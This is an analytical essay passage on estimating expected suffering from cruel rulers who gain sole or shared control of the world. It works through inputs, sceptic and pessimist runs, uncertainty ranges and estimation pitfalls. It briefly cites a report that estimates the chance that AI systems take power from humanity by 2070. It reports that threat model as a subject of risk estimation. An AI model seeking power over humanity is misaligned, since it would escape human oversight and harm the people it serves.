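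Proportionality also fails if a ruler wants no more than a certain number of victims. The next table keeps the inputs of 10, 17, 75, 50 and 1 percent, and gives expected suffering as a percentage of the suffering a sole ruler with the same preferences would cause.

| How suffering grows with resources | Sole control | Divided world |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1.7% | 0.375% |
| Four times the resources, twice the suffering | 1.7% | 3.75% |
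| Not at all, because the ruler wants a fixed number of victims | 1.7% | 37.5% |

In the last row, the suffering a ruler causes doesn't depend on how much of the world they control. For example, a sadist with a thousand enemies could torture them all with 1 percent of the world's resources as easily as with 100 percent. Only the chance that such a person holds any power matters, so the divided world has 22 times the expected suffering of the undivided one. The two worlds have equal expected suffering when doubling a ruler's resources increases the suffering they cause by about 60 percent.

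Most cruel rulers probably belong near the bottom of the table, but the rows can't be added together, because a ruler in the first row might torture trillions and one in the last a thousand. Even if only one cruel ruler in a million wanted unlimited suffering, that ruler could account for most of the expected total. So for the worst outcomes, it is fair to assume proportionality, and sole control remains the bigger danger. An estimate limited to human victims in this century should give the divided world much more weight.

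Rivals can reduce the total. If they stopped the cruelty by force in a third of cases, the divided world's 0.375 percent would fall to 0.25 percent. They could also buy the ruler off with a small share of their resources, since a power with 1 percent of everything would double its holdings if the others gave up about 1 percent of theirs. Most sadists might accept that, though fanatics probably wouldn't. But rewarding people for not being cruel gives others a reason to become cruel. The fanaticism essay mentions the risk that some would change their own preferences to value suffering so that they could drive a harder bargain.

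Rival powers can also increase suffering through the threats and wars described earlier. The expected share in cruel hands leaves out much of this suffering, because people who aren't cruel can also cause it. With the original inputs, a divided world would be as bad as sole control only if threats and wars caused about three and a half times as much suffering as the cruel power causes on its own territory.

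## A full worked estimate, and how to check one

This section works through the whole formula once, using the figures that earlier sections give for each factor. These inputs are illustrative. Some are based on evidence, others are guesses, and another careful person could easily choose differently. The estimate counts only deliberate cruelty by malevolent controllers.

The estimate starts with the expected share of the world's resources controlled by cruel actors, which combines P(c), P(m given c) and s. In the previous section, this was 1.7 percent from sole control plus 0.375 percent from a divided world, or about 2.1 percent in total.

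| Factor | Input | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of resources in cruel hands | 2.1% | 1 in 48 |
| a, the chance that the ruler acts on a large scale | 10% | 1 in 480 |
| d, the chance that it lasts | 50% | 1 in 960 |
| f, the fraction of resources that goes to causing suffering | 1% | 1 in 96,000 |
| i, the suffering per unit compared with the worst possible | 1 | 1 in 96,000 |

The estimated expected suffering is about 1/100,000 of that in the worst physically possible outcome, in which someone is certain to control everything forever and uses all of it to create agony.

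### What the number means

That figure is an average over many possible futures, and hardly any of them are close to the average. On these inputs, there is a 98 percent chance that no malevolent ruler causes lasting suffering on a large scale. There is a 1.9 percent chance that the ruler of a small power does (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5), and a 1 in 1,200 chance that a ruler of the whole world does (0.10 × 0.17 × 0.1 × 0.5). The 1 percent for f assumed that only one cruel ruler in fifty spends half of all resources on causing suffering. The chance of a world ruler who does so is therefore 1 in 59,000, and that possibility accounts for 82 percent of the total.

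The same inputs could therefore give 2 percent, 1 in 1,200 or 1 in 59,000 as "the probability of a catastrophe". Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, argues that this probability depends on how severe the catastrophe has to be, and that analysts must account for severity when they estimate it.

A hundred-thousandth of the worst case can still be vast. Suppose the worst case is 10 billion people in agony for a million years. The expected suffering is then about 100 billion person-years, 200 times what ten million prisoners would endure in fifty years of torture camps. If digital minds can suffer, the worst case is far larger. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, enough to run 4 trillion trillion minds at the human body's 100 watts each. A hundred-thousandth of their agony would be 40 billion billion person-years for every year it lasted.

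The inputs are probably too high. In the earlier comparison of cruelty with indifference, all deliberate cruelty under sole control came to 15 millionths of the worst case. Multiplying that by a 10 percent chance of sole control gives 1.5 millionths, but the run above gives 8.5 millionths for sole control by malevolent people alone. Much of the difference comes from i, which was only 0.3 in the earlier comparison.

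### A sceptic and a pessimist

The next table repeats the run for two people who disagree about everything except the method.

| Factor | Illustrative | Sceptic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sole control | 10% | 1%: coups almost never succeed in mature democracies, and rival powers would resist | 20%: takeoff is fast and the leader stays ahead |
| Chance that the sole controller is malevolent | 17% | 6%: dark traits make people only three times as likely to win | 38%: they make people thirty times as likely to win |
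| Expected cruel share from a divided world | 0.375% | 0.075%: a 20% chance that a cruel power survives, with 0.5% of resources | 3%: an 80% chance that one survives, with 5% of resources |
| a | 10% | 1%: most sadists want few victims | 40%: machines do the work and nobody changes the ruler's mind |
| d | 50% | 5%: past rulers who wanted permanence failed to get it | 60%: AI prevents revolts and quarrels over succession |
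| f | 1% | 0.1%: cruel rulers run out of enemies | 10%: one in five wants as much suffering as possible and spends half of everything on it |
| i | 1 | 0.1: the victims are humans, who need food and cells | 1: the victims are digital |
| **Result** | **1 in 96,000** | **1 in 15 billion** | **1 in 390** |

The pessimist's answer is 38 million times the sceptic's, although they differ by at most a factor of 100 on any input. If there are 10 billion possible victims over a million years, the sceptic expects about 700,000 person-years of agony and the pessimist expects 25 trillion.

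The sceptic's answer has a weakness that the pessimist's doesn't share. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe X, where A means that the argument is sound, is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the report is flawed. The reader should then put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

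The same reasoning applies to expected suffering. If the sceptic is 99.9 percent sure of the argument, and the illustrative run is right in the remaining 0.1 percent of cases, the sceptic's figure rises from 1 in 15 billion to about 1 in 96 million. Even 99.9 percent confidence would be generous. Ord and colleagues cite a model of retractions in biomedical journals, which estimates that 0.1 to 1 percent of papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many wrong papers are never retracted. A sceptic can reasonably believe that the danger is small, but nobody knows enough about this subject to justify a figure as low as 1 in 15 billion.

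### Which inputs matter most

With every input at its illustrative value, the estimate is 10.4 millionths of the worst case. The results below, in the same unit, come from changing one input at a time while the others stay the same.

| Input changed | With the sceptic's value | With the pessimist's value | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1.0 | 104 | 100 |
| a | 1.0 | 42 | 40 |
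| d | 1.0 | 12 | 12 |
| i | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of sole control | 2.7 | 19 | 7 |
| Chance that the sole controller is malevolent | 4.9 | 21 | 4 |
| Expected cruel share from a divided world | 8.9 | 24 | 2.6 |

The inputs with the best evidence are near the bottom. Political scientists have counted hundreds of coups, and psychologists have tested thousands of people for dark traits, but hardly anything is known about what fraction of an economy a sadist with absolute power would spend on torture.

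This is partly because the last four factors multiply everything, so raising one of them tenfold raises the total tenfold. The chance of sole control affects only one of the two routes to power. Even if that chance were zero, the divided world would still contribute 1.9 millionths.

The ranking also depends on the ranges. The pessimist can't go above 1 for i, so its spread depends on how low the sceptic goes, and a sceptic who chose 0.001 would move i to the top. The table also leaves out the size of the worst case. In the examples above, allowing for digital minds raised the number of possible victims from 10 billion to 4 trillion trillion, a bigger change than all seven rows together could make.

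### Ranges in place of single figures

Multiplying single best guesses can badly misrepresent what people know. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows this with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. The paper's simplest example has nine factors, each of which could be anything between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives every star a one in a billion chance of being inhabited, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 inhabited ones, and an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. But drawing each factor at random from its range leaves the galaxy empty 21 percent of the time.

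They also drew at random from the values that scientists had published for each factor of the real equation. The median result was 100 civilisations and the mean was 53 million. A few enormous results raised the mean without affecting the median.

Expected suffering is a mean, so very high possible totals can pull it far above the best guess. Suppose the total is equally likely to be a hundredth of the best guess, equal to it, or a hundred times as large. The mean is then (0.01 + 1 + 100) / 3, or about 34 times the best guess. The high case raises the mean much more than the low case lowers it, because the total can be many times the best guess but can't fall below zero.

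Analysts often describe this kind of uncertainty with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If there is a 90 percent chance that the true value lies within a factor of 100 of the median, the standard deviation σ of the natural logarithm is ln(100) / 1.645, or 2.8. The mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, or about 50 times the median here. The true value has a 92 percent chance of being below the mean, and the top 5 percent of cases account for 88 percent of the mean.

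If 1 in 96,000 were a median with that much uncertainty, the mean would be about 1 in 1,900. But this 50-fold correction doesn't always apply, because when the inputs are averages and vary independently, their product is already the mean. The illustrative run mixes averages with best guesses. The 1 percent for f is an average over fifty rulers, while the 10 percent for a is closer to a single best guess.

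Upper limits narrow the gap between mean and median. The best guess for the chance that a regime lasts is 50 percent. If the true value were equally likely to be a tenth of that, equal to it, or ten times it, the three values would be 5, 50 and 500 percent, and their average would be 185 percent. But a chance can't exceed 100 percent, and capping the top value there lowers the average to 52 percent, barely above the best guess. A log-normal curve has no upper limit, so it assigns some probability to impossible values, such as a 500 percent chance that a regime lasts or a ruler spending ten times what they own.

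To see how ranges affect the whole estimate, we can draw each factor from a log-uniform distribution between the sceptic's value and the pessimist's, so that f is as likely to be between 0.1 and 1 percent as between 1 and 10 percent. The share in cruel hands counts as one factor, between 0.135 and 10.6 percent. If the factors vary independently, the estimate has a median of 0.4 millionths and a mean of 4.7 millionths, 11 times the median. A log-normal total with the same spread would have a mean 15 times its median.

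This version also shows that the 38 million-fold gap between the sceptic and the pessimist exaggerates the uncertainty. The total has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 47 of the median, which is a range of around 2,000-fold. All the inputs are very unlikely to be at their lowest at once. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) warn against multiplying the ends of ranges together.

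### Too many steps

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and concluded that he had about a 2 percent chance of winning it. By the same method, Trump's chance after he had passed four stages should have been 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Each probability should assume that Trump succeeded at all the earlier stages, and people find it hard to imagine how much that would change their minds. They also avoid very high probabilities for fear of sounding overconfident, so every added stage lowers the final estimate.

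The earlier estimate that a is 1.4 percent came from five guesses. If each guess was a fifth too low, the right answer is 4.4 percent, about three times as high.

Not everyone agrees that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the probabilities of many steps to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a trap. One commenter said that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Silver's failure shows how the error happens, but we can't infer how often it happens from a single case that Yudkowsky picked after it had gone wrong.

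*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a chain of this kind to estimate the chance that AI systems take power from humanity by 2070. Its first four steps have probabilities of 65, 80, 40 and 65 percent, which multiply to 13.5 percent. To check for bias, the author redid the argument with fewer steps, and also estimated the probability that things go well. A shorter argument isn't automatically better, because it can hide how many things have to happen. But if the long and short versions give very different estimates, at least one is wrong.

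Group estimates can also go wrong when the median answers for each step are multiplied together. Suppose three people put the chance of sole control at 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the chance that sole control would lead to mass torture at 90, 50 and 10 percent. Multiplying the two medians gives 25 percent. But multiplying each person's own two answers gives 9, 25 and 9 percent, with a median of 9. Beard and colleagues note that this can happen with surveys about superintelligence and extinction, so a survey should ask about the final outcome as well as the steps.

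### Factors that move together

A fast takeoff would make sole control more likely, and it would probably also make the ruler harder to remove and the economy big enough for cruelty on a huge scale. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, with these invented inputs:

| | Fast | Slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sole control | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| d | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| f | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
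| **Product** | **0.31%** | **0.0002%** | **0.15%** |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.05 percent, a third of the correct 0.15 percent. Multiplying averages would instead overstate the danger if the factors were linked in the opposite direction, for example if the people who win a fast race were less malevolent than those who win a slow one, perhaps because they had less time to scheme.

The run with ranges assumed that the factors were independent. If they all rose and fell together, the median would stay at 0.4 millionths, but the mean would rise from 4.7 to 146 millionths. The actual degree of dependence is somewhere between these two cases, and nobody has the data to estimate it.

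The simplest remedy is to do the sum separately for each kind of takeoff and then average the results. Beard and colleagues describe a more thorough remedy, a Bayesian network. In this diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Takeoff speed would have arrows to sole control, d and f, so changing it would change all three. Engineers more often use fault trees, which combine failures with "and" and "or", but Beard and colleagues think these handle linked causes much worse. However, somebody has to fill in every table in a network, and with so little evidence, the answer could depend mostly on the probabilities that person started with.

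### Missed routes and double counting

A chain of steps gives the probability of one route to the outcome, which can still happen by another route if a step is false. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* treats its total as a lower bound for this reason.

The illustrative run leaves out retributivists and fanatics without dark traits, who together accounted for more than a quarter of the deliberate suffering in the earlier comparison. It also leaves out threats, wars and a malevolent ruler of the United States who can't dominate China. The last of these accounts for about 0.26 percentage points of cruel share, and adding it alone would raise the total by an eighth. A reader can look for other missing routes by supposing that one step is false and trying to tell a believable story in which mass torture happens anyway.

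Double counting is easy to miss. The 0.375 percent for the divided world already includes a 50 percent chance that the cruel power persists, and the run then multiplies it by a d of 50 percent. If "persists" means that the regime is permanent, the estimate has discounted for the same thing twice. Applying d only to sole control would raise the total from 10.4 to 12.3 millionths.

A worse case may involve a and f. The estimate assumes that one malevolent ruler in ten acts on a large scale (a) and that one cruel ruler in fifty wants unlimited suffering (f). If the second figure describes all malevolent rulers, the extreme ones are all among the tenth who act, and make up one in five of them. Then f should be 20 percent, and the total is ten times too low. Writing down which group each fraction refers to would prevent this. For events that add together, Beard and colleagues recommend dividing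 the danger into threats that can't overlap before assigning probabilities.

### One guess that decides the answer

Beard and colleagues describe two teams that used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza research would cause a pandemic. The model multiplied the chance that somebody in the laboratory catches the virus by the chance that it escapes. The teams read the historical evidence differently, and one team's estimate was more than ten million times the other's.

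That model could draw on records of laboratory accidents, but there are no records for f. Reporting only the final total makes a guess about how hypothetical tyrants would spend their resources look like a result about coups and psychology. It is more honest to report totals for several values of f (for example, 1, 10 and 100 millionths when f is 0.1, 1 and 10 percent), so that readers can see how strongly the total depends on the guess.

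Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards, and rated simple models of this type low for rigour and handling of uncertainty. Nearly half of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on personal opinion. They prefer methods in which a group of experts give estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise the estimates. This would probably help with the chance of sole control, where experts know different things. It would help less with f, because nobody knows much about it.

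Simple arithmetic mistakes matter too. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in around 88 percent of spreadsheets in use, and a study that found flaws in about 11 percent of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying errors. In a product of seven numbers, one misplaced decimal point changes the answer tenfold, and this subject is so strange that nobody would notice the mistake from the answer alone.

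### Whether to act on tiny probabilities

Most of the illustrative total comes from an event with a 1 in 59,000 chance. People who agree on every input may still disagree about how much attention such an unlikely event deserves.

Expected suffering is a risk-neutral measure, so it counts a 1 in 59,000 chance of 59,000 units of suffering as exactly as bad as one unit for certain. The standard objection is Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger threatens to use magic powers to torture a trillion people unless you give him your wallet. You are almost sure he is lying, but if you are strictly risk-neutral, he can always name a number of victims large enough to make you hand over your wallet.

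One answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Gregory Lewis, as summarised in the newsletter Future Matters, notes that society takes risks of about one in a million seriously in aviation safety and asteroid defence. In the illustrative run, the chance of lasting mass cruelty by a world ruler is 1 in 1,200, well above that level. On the sceptic's inputs it is 1 in 3.3 million, which is below it. Some apparent disputes about how to treat small probabilities may therefore be disputes about how likely a coup is.

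In reply to Lewis, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued that a chance below one in a million can still matter if the evidence for it is solid. The chance of casting the deciding vote in a huge election is tiny, but it follows from known facts about elections. The chance that a sadist would spend half the world's resources on torture has no such support. That is a fair reason to give this chance less weight than its size suggests, though Ord and colleagues showed that ignorance can also make a very small estimate too low.

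Thresholds also have a practical flaw, because people can divide any danger into parts that each fall below the threshold. A 1 in 1,200 chance of mass cruelty becomes 2,000 chances of less than one in a million each if somebody lists the possible rulers separately. A threshold therefore has to apply to the whole danger, and people can disagree about what that includes.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the mugging objection because the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That reply works for AI catastrophe in general, but less well for the worst kind of malevolent control, where even the generous illustrative inputs give a probability of 1 in 59,000. The paper's other reply, that doing nothing is also a choice, applies more widely.

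"Risk-averse" is a poor label for people who want to ignore small chances, because risk aversion can also be a reason to give those chances more weight. Suppose one programme is certain to prevent a billion person-years of agony, and another would cut the 1 in 59,000 chance by a tenth. If the worst case is again 10 billion people for a million years, the second programme prevents 8.5 billion person-years on average, but there is only 1 chance in 590,000 that it makes any difference. A risk-neutral funder chooses the second programme, while a funder who strongly wants to avoid achieving nothing chooses the first. But a funder who is risk-averse about suffering itself, as people who insure their houses are about fire, gives the worst outcomes extra weight and prefers the second programme even more strongly than the risk-neutral funder does.

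Calculation can't settle which attitude to risk is right. An estimator can make the choice easier by publishing the probabilities and the amounts of suffering separately, so that a reader who rejects risk neutrality can still use them.

### A checklist for a reviewer

- Redo the multiplication by hand, with the units written out.
- For every probability, write down the event, the deadline and what it assumes has already happened.
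- Mark each input as data, an expert's judgement or a guess, and as an average or a most likely value.
- Estimate the final outcome directly, before looking at the product of the steps.
- Repeat the sum separately for fast and slow takeoff.
- Make one step false and look for another way to the same outcome. Do this for every step.
- Look for a single fact that lowers two factors.
- Raise and lower the most influential guess tenfold, and see whether the decision it was meant to inform would change.
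- Ask who chose the inputs. The author of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* admits that friends and colleagues who discuss the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it.
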